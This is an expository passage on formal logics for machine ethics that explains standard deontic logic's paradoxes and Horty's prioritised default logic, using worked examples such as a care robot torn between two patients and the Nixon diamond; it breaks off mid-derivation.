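# Default logic and STIT logic as formal tools for moral reasoning in machines

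## Moral rules for machines and what standard deontic logic leaves out

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents behave, and where possible reason, morally. These agents include driverless cars, drones, care robots and programs that only advise people. One branch of the field uses logic. Designers write moral rules in a formal language, and the machine works out from them what it ought to do. Default logic and STIT logic are two candidates for that language. Default logic represents rules that hold unless something defeats them, as an emergency might defeat the rule "keep your promises". STIT logic, where STIT stands for "seeing to it that", represents what an agent brings about by its choices.

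### Stated rules and trained behaviour

In the early summer of 2016, twenty-six researchers from robotics, philosophy, law and other fields met for five days at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, to discuss how to engineer a moral agent. The four organisers, Michael Fisher, Christian List, Marija Slavkovik and Alan Winfield, wrote up the results. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, sorts the field into two main approaches, with hybrids in between.

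Under the constraint-based approach, designers state rules and the system checks its actions against them. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the famous example: a robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, it must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Fisher and colleagues treat these laws as a toy example, and the laws do leave some conflicts unresolved. Suppose a machine can spare one person a grave harm or several people a lesser one, but can't do both. Either choice breaks the first law, which gives no way to rank them. Real moral rules are also vague, depend on context and clash with each other, and nobody has completely formalised common-sense morality.

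In the training approach, designers collect a large set of moral problems, label each with the judgement they want, and let a learning system find the pattern, without formalising the rules themselves. A similar system learns to spot cancer cells in medical images in much the same way. As of 2016, training was slow, expensive and error-prone, and each new system might need its own training. The need for separate training is less of a concern now that a single trained model serves a huge range of uses. Two other objections remain more convincing. Somebody has to decide which judgements go into the examples, and even moral philosophers disagree about many of them. A system that learned its morality from data also may not be able to explain why the action it chose was right.

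When moral reasoning consists of formulas, an engineer can try to prove that it has the intended properties, which computer scientists call formal verification. A trained system has to be tested instead, preferably before it is deployed. This gives stated rules an advantage, but a limited one, because proving that a machine follows its rules does not prove that the rules are good. The comparison also comes from a seminar whose organisers concede, on Schloss Dagstuhl's web page *Engineering Moral Agents*, that the machine-learning community was "severely under-represented".

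Kai Spiekermann, a participant from the London School of Economics, thought the constraint-based approach doesn't have to wait for a complete moral code, because humans don't have one either. They agree on the clear cases, argue about the hard ones, and count as moral agents partly because they can reason about their choices and justify them. Fisher and colleagues raise the related question of whether a machine needs only the right answer about what to do or also the right reason for it. Two moral theories can recommend the same action for different reasons, so a machine could choose the right action for the wrong reason.

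If the "why" matters, the machine needs an explicit representation of moral reasoning, and Fisher and colleagues describe several. Decision theory assigns numbers to outcomes and maximises them. A scheme by Franz Dietrich and Christian List describes a moral theory by the properties it treats as relevant and how it ranks them. The logical approaches include the philosopher John Horty's default logic, which he applies to legal and moral reasoning. They also include the work of the computer scientist Marek Sergot, who uses deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and STIT logic to study the duties agents have towards one another. The two men's interests overlap, as Sergot's talk at the seminar dealt with prioritised imperatives that have exceptions, a topic closer to Horty's work.

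### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark here is standard deontic logic, which descends from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. He proposed that obligation and permission relate to each other as necessity and possibility do. Something is possible if it is not necessarily false, and likewise an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it.

McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, set out the system that grew from this. OA reads "it is obligatory that A". PA reads "it is permissible that A", and is shorthand for ¬O¬A. To ordinary propositional logic the system adds two axioms and a rule:

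- **K:** O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- **D:** OA → PA. Whatever is obligatory is permissible.
- **RN:** if A is a theorem of the logic, then OA is a theorem too.

RN looks strange because it makes every logical truth obligatory. Von Wright rejected it, but most later logicians have tolerated it as a convenience. The principle in the logic of necessity that whatever is necessary is true doesn't carry over to obligation, because people break their obligations and so OA should not imply A.

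The operators are defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. Each world has a non-empty set of ideal alternatives, the worlds where everything goes as the first world's norms require. OA is true at a world when A holds in all of its ideal alternatives, and PA is true when A holds in at least one.

K and RN together entail that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. RN makes A → B obligatory, and K then lets us derive OB from OA. This has odd results. "The letter is in the post" implies "the letter is in the post or on the fire", so a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

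Fisher and colleagues argue that many logical formalisms can accommodate competing moral theories without dictating the verdict. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, gives reason to doubt this for standard deontic logic, where O(A ∧ B) → OA is a theorem. Suppose a man's former girlfriend has invited him to her wedding. The best thing he could do is accept and behave himself. He could behave, but if he accepts he will in fact misbehave, which would be worse than declining. Some consequentialists judge an act by comparing what would happen if the agent did it with what would happen if the agent didn't. On that test he ought to accept-and-behave, but it's false that he ought to accept. The theorem rules out their position on logical grounds alone. Nair doesn't think logic must be neutral between moral theories, and holds that both should be judged by the same evidence, but the example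 gives designers who want a neutral formalism reason to be cautious about standard deontic logic.

Conflicting obligations are a more direct problem. Standard deontic logic makes them contradictory in three lines:

1. OA ∧ O¬A (suppose that two obligations conflict)
2. ¬O¬A (from OA, by axiom D and the definition of P)
3. O¬A ∧ ¬O¬A (from lines 1 and 2, a contradiction)

The same result follows from the picture of ideal worlds, because there is at least one ideal world, and both A and ¬A would have to hold in it.

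Yet people often have conflicting obligations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, someone promises one friend to meet Jones now and promises another friend not to. Making both promises was foolish, but the description of the resulting conflict is coherent. In a second example from the same entry, a parent has a lunch appointment at noon and a choking child who needs to go to the hospital at noon. The duty to the child clearly outranks the duty to keep the appointment, but standard deontic logic can't represent that ranking because its obligation operator, O, has only one strength.

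Dropping axiom D does little to solve the problem of conflicting obligations. Without it, OA and O¬A can both hold, but K and RN still combine them into O(A ∧ ¬A). A contradiction implies everything, so everything becomes obligatory. For example, a robot obligated to keep two clashing appointments would also be obligated to flood the building.

### What to do after failing a duty

Sometimes a duty fails because somebody just doesn't do it, and then there is usually something they ought to do about it. Philosophers call this second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how badly standard deontic logic copes with such duties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has a version with a promise to help a friend on Friday. Write k for "you keep the promise" and a for "you apologise":

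1. Ok (you ought to keep the promise)
2. O(k → ¬a) (it ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise)
3. ¬k → Oa (if you don't keep it, you ought to apologise)
4. ¬k (you don't keep it)

Lines 1 and 2 give O¬a by axiom K, and lines 3 and 4 give Oa. Axiom D excludes such a pair, so an ordinary story about a broken promise and an apology is formalized as a contradiction.

Rewriting line 2 or line 3 doesn't help, because the rewritten line follows from another line, even though the four statements seem independent. If line 2 becomes k → O¬a, it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. If line 3 becomes O(¬k → a), it follows from line 1.

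A more natural repair is to assign the duties to different times, so that the duty to help lasts until Friday and the duty to apologise starts afterwards. That works for promises, but not for an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. A housing community has a rule against dogs, and a rule that if there is a dog there must be a warning sign. There is a dog, so both rules apply at the same moment, and neither concerns anything that anyone does.

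Violated duties are easy to confuse with duties that have exceptions. A broken promise was still binding when it was broken, which is why an apology is due. A parent who misses a lunch appointment to help a choking child hasn't broken a duty in the same sense, because the duty to keep the appointment was overridden. A logic that handles exceptions well may therefore still need something extra to handle violations.

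### A robot, two patients and a nurse

In a constructed case, a care robot must bring Ann her medicine at noon. Just before noon, Ben falls, and the robot can't both help him and bring the medicine on time. A nurse could also help Ben.

Let m stand for "the robot brings Ann her medicine at noon" and h for "the robot helps Ben", and suppose the designers have given the robot both obligations, Om and Oh, but it can't do both. The result in standard deontic logic depends on how the designers represent this conflict. If they build it into the logic, so that h → ¬m holds in every world under consideration, then Oh implies O¬m, which contradicts Om. If they treat it as a fact about this particular day, there is no contradiction, but the robot does both in the ideal worlds, so it is obliged to do something it can't. Neither result helps the robot decide what to do.

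Writing an exception into the rule, as in "bring the medicine at noon unless someone has fallen", covers Ben's fall but not a fire, a mislabelled bottle, or a false alarm about Ben, when the medicine should go out after all. The list of exceptions has no natural end, and the exceptions have exceptions of their own. But they can't be left out either. If the rule is "if it is noon, the robot ought to bring the medicine", with the ordinary "if" of propositional logic, then "if it is noon and Ben has fallen, the robot ought to bring the medicine" follows, because adding conditions never removes the duty.

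Deontic logicians have long known about this problem. McNamara and Prakken illustrate it with a salt shaker: you should let someone use yours if they ask, but not if they ask and you know it contains poison. One response is a two-place operator, O(A/B), which reads "A ought to be the case, given B" and, on a standard account, is true when A holds in the best of the worlds where B holds. The best worlds where someone asks for the salt needn't be worlds where it contains poison, so the duty to share it on request no longer implies a duty to share it when you know it is poisoned. But the logic also no longer lets us infer "the robot ought to help" from "given that Ben has fallen, the robot ought to help" and "Ben has fallen".

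The designers want a rule that yields its conclusion when its condition holds, unless something more important comes up. Default rules are built to do this. *Some Technical Challenges in Designing an Artificial Moral Agent* identifies moral conflicts and priorities among norms as serious challenges for any logic of moral reasoning, and uses a variation of default logic to address them.

The nurse could also help Ben. Let H stand for "Ben gets help", whoever gives it. OH seems right, and it is consistent with the duty to bring Ann her medicine, since in an ideal world the nurse goes to Ben and the robot goes to Ann. But OH doesn't specify who must help Ben. If the robot and the nurse each count on the other to do it, Ben stays on the floor, and we can't tell from the formula whose failure that was.

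If each agent's action gets its own letter, like the h above, nothing in propositional logic connects "the robot helps Ben" with "Ben gets help". Sergot's *Normative Positions* supplies the connection with an operator E_a, where E_a A means that agent a brings it about that A. Sergot assumes only two things about the operator. If a brings it about that A, then A is true, and if A and B are logically equivalent, then a brings it about that A exactly when a brings it about that B. E_a A can be true whether or not the agent acts knowingly or on purpose.

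With r for the robot and n for the nurse, O E_r H puts the duty on the robot and O E_n H puts it on the nurse. Each implies OH, because E_r H and E_n H each imply H, but OH implies neither O E_r H nor O E_n H. Both duties can hold at once, as in Sergot's example of two people who each have a duty to see that the same library book gets back on time. A third formula, O(E_r H ∨ E_n H), means that one or other of them must bring it about that Ben gets help. Sergot uses an example of two neighbours and a fence to show that such an obligation can hold while neither agent has an individual obligation. This may well be Ben's situation. If so, the designer has to give the robot some way of telling whether the nurse is coming, because it can't act on a shared duty without one.

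### Who created the two logics

Fisher and colleagues pair default logic with Horty and STIT with Sergot, but Horty and Sergot did not invent these logics.

Nuel Belnap's *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991) traces the modal study of agency, which treats "a sees to it that" as an operator on sentences, to Anselm of Canterbury in about 1100. Stig Kanger put "sees to it that" inside an "ought" in 1957, and Brian Chellas followed in 1969 with what Belnap believes was the first such logic to have an explicit semantics. Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced STIT proper in 1988, as *Stit and the language of agency* (1991) records. Chellas later compared his 1969 proposal with STIT in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*.

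In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) built on Belnap and Perloff's treatment of action by proposing an operator for what an agent ought to do. His book *Agency and Deontic Logic* followed in 2001. Bartha (2002), in a review, called the book a major advance for a field in "moderate crisis", with many different systems.

Sergot's framework instead generalises a theory of duties and rights by Kanger and Lars Lindahl. Its operator E_a stands for a range of possible notions of action, and Sergot names the STIT operators as instances of this general approach. A result that rests only on Sergot's two assumptions therefore holds for any STIT operator that satisfies them. A result about a STIT operator need not hold for E_a, because the STIT operator can obey further laws that Sergot doesn't assume.

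The computer scientist Raymond Reiter developed default logic. His *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), a technical report that became a journal article in 1980, is about how to reason with partial knowledge of the world by drawing conclusions that later observations may overturn. Reiter's report wasn't concerned with morality, but Horty adapted and developed the logic into a theory of how reasons support actions as well as beliefs. *The Logic of Reasons* (2018) describes this work, and Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) gives the full account.

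## Default rules, priorities and extensions

In ordinary logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If "Tweety flies" follows from what you know now, it will still follow whatever else you learn. Logicians call this monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* contrasts it with reasoning from rules of thumb, where new information can remove a conclusion.

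Programs need the second kind of reasoning too. In an example from Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), a travel program assumes that its customer will start from Palo Alto and plans a trip. It then learns that the customer is starting from Los Angeles. The assumption was sensible, but the program has to undo the first leg of the trip, and possibly the last.

Reiter also discusses birds, which became the standard example. Suppose a program contains "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly". These contradict each other as soon as there is a penguin. Listing the exceptions doesn't help, even if the list is complete. A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird can't infer that she flies, because it can't prove that she isn't a penguin, an ostrich or anything else on the list. In the same way, a care robot would have to prove that nobody had fallen and nothing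 was on fire before it could bring Ann her medicine.

Reiter's alternative was to let the program draw the conclusion when it finds nothing against it. His early version ran into trouble with pairs of rules like "if you can't deduce A, infer B" and "if you can't deduce B, infer A". Applying either rule blocks the other, so the conclusions depend on which one the program applies first. In 1978 Reiter called such behaviour unacceptable, but the logic he published in 1980 allows a theory to have several rival sets of conclusions, which he called extensions. In a review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) points out that this was a big departure, because logicians normally expect a theory to have one set of consequences.

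### Horty's definitions

Horty adds priorities to Reiter's logic and derives extensions in two steps, first working out which rules a reasoner should accept and then what follows from them. His talk slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, give the definitions, and *Believing in Default Rules*, by Andersen and Rendsvig, restates them from his 2012 book.

A default theory has three parts:

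- **W** is a set of ordinary statements, the facts that the reasoner takes as given.
- **D** is a set of default rules. The rule A ⇒ B supports B when A holds. (The plain arrow → is still the "if" of propositional logic.)
- **<** is a priority order on the rules, where d1 < d2 means that d2 has the higher priority.

No rule outranks itself, and if d3 outranks d2 and d2 outranks d1, then d3 outranks d1. Some pairs of rules may have no ranking. Horty allows this because some rules are impossible to compare and others are equally important. Andersen and Rendsvig think the second reason calls for a different kind of order that can record ties. Priorities can come from several places. For example, a more specific rule might outrank a general one, a reliable witness an unreliable one, or a colonel a major. For now they are fixed in advance, although Horty also has a version in which the reasoner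 works them out.

A scenario S is any subset of the rules in D. Write Conc(S) for the conclusions of the rules in S, and X ⊢ A for "A follows from X in ordinary logic". Relative to a scenario S, a rule d is:

- **triggered** if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ the premise of d
- **conflicted** if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ the negation of d's conclusion
- **defeated** if there is a triggered rule d′ with d < d′, and W together with the conclusion of d′ ⊢ the negation of d's conclusion
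- **binding** if it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. A proper scenario is a stable scenario that also passes a test for circular support. The penguin and Nixon examples below don't require this test. If S is a proper scenario, the set of everything that follows from W ∪ Conc(S) is an extension.

In Horty's theory, a reason is the premise of a triggered rule. A defeated rule can still be triggered, so its premise can still be a reason, even though it is outweighed.

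The book includes W in the definition of defeat, but the slides leave it out, which changes the result for the care robot. Let d1 be "if it is noon, bring Ann her medicine" and d2 be "if Ben has fallen, help him", with d1 < d2. The two actions conflict only because W contains the fact that the robot can't do both; they don't contradict each other logically. With W in the definition, d2 defeats d1 and the only stable scenario is {d2}. Without it, {d1} is also stable, so the designers' priority has no effect.

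### The penguin

Tweety is now a penguin. The theory is:

- W = {Penguin, Penguin → Bird}
- d1: Bird ⇒ Flies
- d2: Penguin ⇒ ¬Flies
- d1 < d2

Two rules give four possible scenarios.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | d1, d2 | none | d1 | d2 | no |
| {d1} | d1, d2 | d2 | d1 | none | no |
| {d2} | d1, d2 | d1 | d1 | d2 | yes |
| {d1, d2} | d1, d2 | d1, d2 | d1 | none | no |

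W alone triggers both rules, since it entails that Tweety is a penguin and a bird. Rule d2 outranks d1 and has the opposite conclusion, so d1 is defeated in every row. The empty scenario fails because it omits d2, which is binding. The scenario {d1} fails because its only member is defeated. In the last row the two conclusions contradict each other, so both rules are conflicted.

That leaves {d2}. The extension contains Penguin, Bird and ¬Flies, along with everything else that follows from them.

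If we replace the fact that Tweety is a penguin with the fact Bird, only d1 is triggered, {d1} is the only stable scenario, and Tweety flies. If we then add Penguin back without removing Bird, the extension no longer contains Flies.

If we delete d1 < d2 and leave the rest alone, {d1} becomes stable too, and the theory gets a second extension in which the penguin flies. The definitions don't automatically give priority to the more specific rule, so the designer has to rank it higher.

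### The Nixon diamond

Sometimes there is no obvious ranking to give. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be pacifists and Republicans tend not to be:

- W = {Quaker, Republican}
- d1: Quaker ⇒ Pacifist
- d2: Republican ⇒ ¬Pacifist
- neither rule outranks the other

With no priorities, no rule can be defeated, so we only have to check triggering and conflict. W triggers both rules in every scenario. In the empty scenario neither rule is conflicted, so both are binding and the scenario isn't stable. In {d1}, the conclusion Pacifist makes d2 conflicted, which leaves d1 as the only binding rule, so {d1} is stable. {d2} is stable by the same reasoning. In {d1, d2}, the conclusions contradict each other, so both rules are conflicted and the scenario isn't stable.

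Each stable scenario gives its own extension. Nixon is a pacifist in the first and isn't in the second. If the designer ranks the Quaker rule above the Republican rule, as Thomason does to illustrate priorities, only the first remains.

### Rules that support themselves

Stability isn't quite enough, because it allows circular reasoning. For example, a theory might have no facts and a single rule, d1: A ⇒ A. In the scenario {d1}, the rule's conclusion A entails its premise, so the rule is triggered. Nothing opposes it, so it is binding and {d1} is stable. The reasoner then believes A on the basis of A alone, and A could be any statement, including "Ben has fallen".

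Nobody would deliberately write a rule whose premise is its own conclusion, but longer circles are easy to write by accident. Suppose we have two sensible rules, "if the monitor shows an alarm, Ben has fallen" and "if Ben has fallen, the monitor shows an alarm". Even if the facts include neither an alarm nor a fall, the scenario containing both rules is stable, because each rule supplies the other's premise.

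Horty blocks these circles by requiring the reasoner to build a scenario up from the facts. The test of a scenario S starts with no rules, so S₀ = ∅. Each later stage Sᵢ₊₁ contains the rules that are triggered in Sᵢ and neither conflicted nor defeated in S. The scenario is proper if the stages together contain exactly the rules in S. The facts don't entail A, so the rule A ⇒ A is never added at any stage. {d1} therefore fails, and the empty scenario is the only proper one. The penguin's {d2} passes at the first stage, as do both of Nixon's scenarios. Andersen and Rendsvig cite Horty's proof that every proper scenario is also stable.

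The test looks for conflict and defeat in S itself rather than in the stage reached so far, as Parent (2011) emphasises in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*. In the Nixon diamond, for example, there are no conclusions to conflict with at the start, so a stage-by-stage check would let both rules in at once and produce a contradiction. The drawback is that a program can't just run the stages forward and see where they end, but has to propose a scenario first and then test it.

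### Losing rules that still defeat others

Awkwardly, the definition of defeat only requires the defeating rule to be triggered, so a rule can defeat another even if it has itself been defeated.

Suppose a nurse tells the care robot to bring Ann tea and a blanket. The ward manager, who outranks the nurse, tells it not to bring tea. A doctor, who outranks them both, tells it to bring tea. Each instruction becomes one default rule. The doctor's rule defeats the manager's, but the manager's rule is still triggered, so it still defeats the nurse's. The robot brings tea and no blanket, although nobody objected to the blanket and the doctor overruled the objection to the tea.

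Horty later revised the definition to deal with such problems, and Parent uses the revised version. Roughly, the reasoner may now use a set of triggered, higher-ranked rules to defeat d only if it can add them to S consistently. It may remove rules from S to make room for them, but only rules that they outrank. The resulting set, together with W, must entail the negation of d's conclusion.

In the tea example, the manager's rule can't be added to the scenario containing the nurse's and doctor's rules without contradicting the doctor's rule, which it isn't allowed to replace. So it no longer defeats the nurse's rule, and Ann gets her blanket. Horty still uses the simpler definition through most of his book because it handles most ordinary examples and is much easier to work with.

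### Theories with no extension

Priorities can also leave a reasoner with no extension at all. Write ⊤ for a statement that is trivially true, so that ⊤ ⇒ A supports A without needing any facts. Horty gives this theory:

- W = ∅
- d1: ⊤ ⇒ A
- d2: A ⇒ ¬A
- d1 < d2

All four scenarios fail:

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | d1 | none | none | d1 | no |
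| {d1} | d1, d2 | d2 | d1 | none | no |
| {d2} | d1 | d1 | none | none | no |
| {d1, d2} | d1, d2 | d1, d2 | d1 | none | no |

If the reasoner accepts neither default, nothing opposes d1, so the reasoner ought to accept it. Once the reasoner accepts d1, its conclusion, A, triggers d2, which outranks d1 and defeats it. If the reasoner keeps only d2, d2 loses its premise, A, and has no support. Keeping both defaults produces a contradiction.

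A designer could accidentally write rules that lead to no stable set of conclusions. For example, one rule might require a ward door to be open by default, while a higher-ranked rule requires any open door to be closed. In a real building, the door would open and close repeatedly. Horty's theory does not represent time, so both rules apply to the door at the same instant and no set of conclusions is stable.

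Horty lists three possible responses to these vicious cycles. The first is to restrict which rules people may write, so that the cycles never arise. The second is to generalise the definition of a proper scenario with tools that philosophers developed for theories of truth, where sentences like "this sentence is false" cause similar trouble. The third is to tolerate the cycles, which Horty calls a benign choice for a reasoner who accepts only what every extension contains.

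That choice is riskier in a machine because, if a theory has no extensions, every statement is trivially in all of them, including "flood the building". A machine that reasons this way would need to check that at least one extension exists before drawing any conclusions.

### How Horty's rules differ from Reiter's

Reiter's own rules are more general. The lecture slides *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* present them with three parts: a prerequisite A, one or more justifications B₁, …, Bₙ, and a consequent C. Such a rule, written A : B₁, …, Bₙ / C, lets the reasoner conclude C if A is established and each justification is separately consistent with what the reasoner believes.

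Finding an extension starts with guessing a set of beliefs E. E is an extension if it equals the smallest set that contains the facts, everything that follows logically from its own members, and the consequent of each rule whose prerequisite it contains and whose justifications E doesn't contradict. The same slides give an equivalent version in stages, which checks prerequisites against the beliefs built up so far and justifications against E. Horty's staged test for proper scenarios divides the checks in the same way.

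Horty's A ⇒ B corresponds to the special case A : B / B, where only the conclusion itself is checked for consistency. Logicians call these rules normal. Reiter's general form also lets a designer write "if the alarm sounds, and it's consistent to assume this isn't a drill, go to Ben". If the robot learns that it is a drill, the rule stops applying and the robot draws no conclusion either way. With only normal rules and priorities, the natural way to stop the robot is a higher-priority rule, "if it's a drill, don't go to Ben", which also supports the opposite conclusion. Horty later added excluded rules, which let a designer switch a rule off without supporting the opposite conclusion.

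Reiter also proved that restricting a theory to normal rules guarantees at least one extension. Without this restriction, a single general rule can leave a theory with no extensions. An example is the rule "if it's consistent to assume A, conclude ¬A". Applying the rule removes its justification, but not applying it leaves the justification intact, so the rule must be applied. Horty starts from normal rules but adds priorities, which removes the guarantee.

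Andersen and Rendsvig report exactly how the two systems are related. When the priority order is empty, Horty's extensions are exactly Reiter's. When there are priorities and finitely many rules, every Horty extension is also a Reiter extension of the same facts and rules without the priorities, so adding priorities can only remove extensions. Priorities reduce the penguin theory from two extensions to one, as the designer wanted, and the door theory from one to none. With infinitely many rules, Horty's logic can produce extensions that Reiter's doesn't.

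### Rules whose premises are unknown

Reiter's and Horty's logics both ignore rules that aren't triggered, and Andersen and Rendsvig think this is a mistake. In their example, a relative is getting married and the only guests are you and your aunt Petunia. You have a reason to go if Petunia goes, because you like her company, and also if she doesn't, because otherwise there would be no guests. You don't know whether she's going, so neither rule is triggered.

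Most people would conclude that they should go. But neither "Petunia goes" nor "Petunia doesn't go" follows from the facts, so neither rule is triggered and neither logic yields a conclusion. This looks like a serious weakness for a machine that has to act on incomplete information. A robot with one rule for when the nurse is on her way and another for when she isn't would do nothing until it found out whether she was coming, even if both rules required it to call a doctor.

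Andersen and Rendsvig propose a logic in which an untriggered rule A ⇒ B can still support the ordinary conditional A → B. The two conditionals about Petunia then together entail that you go. Their logic also guarantees at least one consistent set of beliefs for any finite set of rules.

One drawback is that, from the rule "if you strike a match, it lights", their reasoner concludes that even a wet match lights when struck, because "if struck, it lights" entails "if struck and wet, it lights". They accept this because a reasoner that doesn't know about wet matches can learn from the failure and change the rules. That is less acceptable for medicines, where a failure could harm someone. Another drawback is that, on the door theory, their definitions give a single answer, that the door is open, which overrides the higher-ranked rule for closing it. Horty's logic gives no answer in this case,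 but the answer given here may not be the one the machine's designer wanted.

### What to conclude from several extensions

The Nixon diamond still needs an answer. Horty considers three.

The reasoner could pick one extension and accept it. Horty thinks this is sensible, but hard to turn into a definition of what follows from a theory, since two reasoners with the same facts and rules could pick different extensions.

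The reasoner could instead accept every conclusion that appears in at least one extension, which logicians call the credulous approach. Horty calls this crazy for beliefs, because the reasoner would believe both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he wasn't. It makes more sense to treat each conclusion as merely believable or, when the rules are about what to do, as something the agent ought to do.

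The third and most popular option is the skeptical approach, which accepts only what appears in every extension. It leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist. The approach has a problem with conclusions that every extension supports, but for different reasons. Suppose that pacifist Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both hawks and doves are politically extreme. Then Nixon is extreme in both extensions, as a dove in one and a hawk in the other. Logicians call this a floating conclusion, and most accept it.

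Horty gives a counterexample to accepting every conclusion that holds in all extensions. Your elderly parents have half a million dollars each. You want to put down a large deposit on a yacht, but you'll lose the deposit unless you inherit at least half a million. Your brother says he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister says she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. Both siblings are normally reliable, but they can't both be right. You inherit half a million in each extension, so a skeptical reasoner who accepts such shared conclusions pays the deposit. But both siblings could be wrong, and you would then lose the deposit.

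A stricter skeptic would accept a conclusion only if the same argument for it appears in every extension. That avoids losing the deposit, but it also rejects some floating conclusions that seem reasonable. In an example Horty takes from Henry Prakken, Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland and has a Norwegian name. He is presumably either Dutch or Norwegian, and either way he probably likes ice skating. Horty leaves open how to tell which floating conclusions to accept. One difference between the examples is that the siblings' disagreement makes both of them less believable, while a Norwegian name doesn't cast doubt on where someone was born.

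Thomason doubts that either the credulous or the skeptical approach is adequate when the extensions are plans. Some plans are better than others, so the agent needs a reasoned way to choose between them, and the part they all share may not be a workable plan. For example, if a robot has two good routes to Ben's room that share only the first corridor, following the shared part takes it only to the end of that corridor.

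## How obligations follow from defaults, and what happens when they conflict

Horty also uses extensions to define what an agent ought to do. His definition starts with reasons, which are the premises of triggered rules. Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch. Your promise triggers the rule "if you promised to meet Emma, meet her" and is therefore a reason to go.

The simplest view is that you ought to do whatever you have an undefeated reason to do. *The Logic of Reasons* attributes this view to Chisholm. Many other philosophers hold a version in which the reasons for an act must outweigh the reasons against it. Both versions are awkward because they require a separate reason for each thing you ought to do. Suppose you have promised to lend a friend $5 tomorrow and to give $5 to charity. You have $15, no way to get more, and a movie tonight costs $7. You ought not to see the movie,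 because you couldn't then keep both promises, but none of your rules is about movies.

Horty finds a proper scenario and looks at everything that follows from it (the extension), rather than trying to derive a new reason from the old ones. Here the scenario contains the two promise rules, and the facts include that you can't see the movie if you pay both sums. The extension therefore contains "you don't see the movie", and for Horty that is enough to make not seeing it obligatory.

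### Two definitions of obligation

If a theory has several extensions, there is a choice to make. Horty gives two definitions:

- **Conflict account:** OA holds if at least one extension contains A.
- **Disjunctive account:** OA holds if every extension contains A.

The conflict and disjunctive accounts of obligation correspond to the credulous and skeptical approaches to belief. The credulous approach is easier to defend for obligations than for beliefs, because people are familiar with having two incompatible duties. The conflict account allows OA and O¬A to hold together, but not OA and ¬OA.

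### Two twins, and a lunch

Two identical twins are drowning and you can save only one. Write First for "you save the first twin" and Second for "you save the second twin":

- W = {Danger1, Danger2, ¬(First ∧ Second)}
- d1: Danger1 ⇒ First
- d2: Danger2 ⇒ Second
- neither rule outranks the other

This works like the Nixon diamond, except that the two conclusions conflict only because of a fact in W. The proper scenarios are {d1} and {d2}, which give two extensions, one containing First and ¬Second, the other containing Second and ¬First.

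On the conflict account, you ought to save the first twin and you ought to save the second, but you have no duty to save both, because no extension contains First ∧ Second. On the disjunctive account, you have no duty to save either twin in particular, but you do have a duty to save one or the other, O(First ∨ Second).

More strangely, the conflict account also implies that you ought to leave the first twin in the water, because one extension contains ¬First and so O¬First holds. Since PA is shorthand for ¬O¬A, saving the first twin is both obligatory and not permitted. The same is true of the second twin, and saving neither isn't permitted either. A rescue robot that ruled out every impermissible act would have no options left. On the disjunctive account, it must save one twin but may choose which one at random.

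The other case is easier. On the way to lunch with Emma you find your friend Max drowning in a canal, and you can't both rescue him and make the lunch:

- W = {Promise, Drowning, ¬(Lunch ∧ Rescue)}
- d1: Promise ⇒ Lunch
- d2: Drowning ⇒ Rescue
- d1 < d2

Rescue and the facts together entail ¬Lunch, and d2 has higher priority than d1, so d1 is defeated and the only proper scenario is {d2}. Both accounts give O Rescue and O¬Lunch, but not O Lunch. The promise is still a reason to meet Emma, because d1 remains triggered. This fits the feeling that you owe her an explanation.

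This works neatly only because W already contains the fact that the agent can't do both. *The Logic of Reasons* points out that the agent may have to infer this from other reasons, such as what transport is available. Suppose we remove ¬(Lunch ∧ Rescue) from W, then add the fact NoTaxi and a rule d3: NoTaxi ⇒ ¬(Lunch ∧ Rescue). Now {d1, d2} is a proper scenario. The agent accepts both duties, concludes that it will do both, and so rejects d3. Thomason calls this kind of reasoning "wishful thinking". {d1, d3} is also a proper scenario, in which the agent goes to lunch and Max drowns.

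Giving d3 the highest priority doesn't help under the simple definition of defeat, because neither d2 nor d3 rules out lunch by itself. Under Horty's revised definition, higher-ranked rules can defeat a default through what they entail together, so with d1 < d2 < d3 the only proper scenario is {d2, d3}, and you rescue Max. So a designer whose robot has to infer what is possible should probably use the revised definition.

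### Combining and weakening obligations

Two patterns of inference seem hard to reject. Weakening lets us infer that you ought to do B if you ought to do A and A entails B. For example, if drivers ought to go no faster than fifty miles per hour, they ought to go no faster than a hundred. Combining lets us infer from OA (you ought to do A) and OB (you ought to do B) that you ought to do both, written O(A ∧ B).

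*The Logic of Reasons* shows why we want to be able to combine obligations and also derive weaker ones from them. The law requires Smith to join the military or perform alternative service. Her religion requires her not to join. It seems to follow that she ought to perform alternative service, but neither duty implies this alone. We have to combine the two duties and then derive the weaker obligation to perform alternative service.

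Unrestricted combining is dangerous when duties conflict, because it turns OA and O¬A into O(A ∧ ¬A). An obvious fix is to combine only duties that are consistent with each other. That isn't enough. Let A be "you meet Sam for a drink" and B be "you throw Sam into a canal", and suppose you have conflicting duties about the drink:

1. OA
2. O¬A
3. O(A ∨ B) (from line 1, by weakening)
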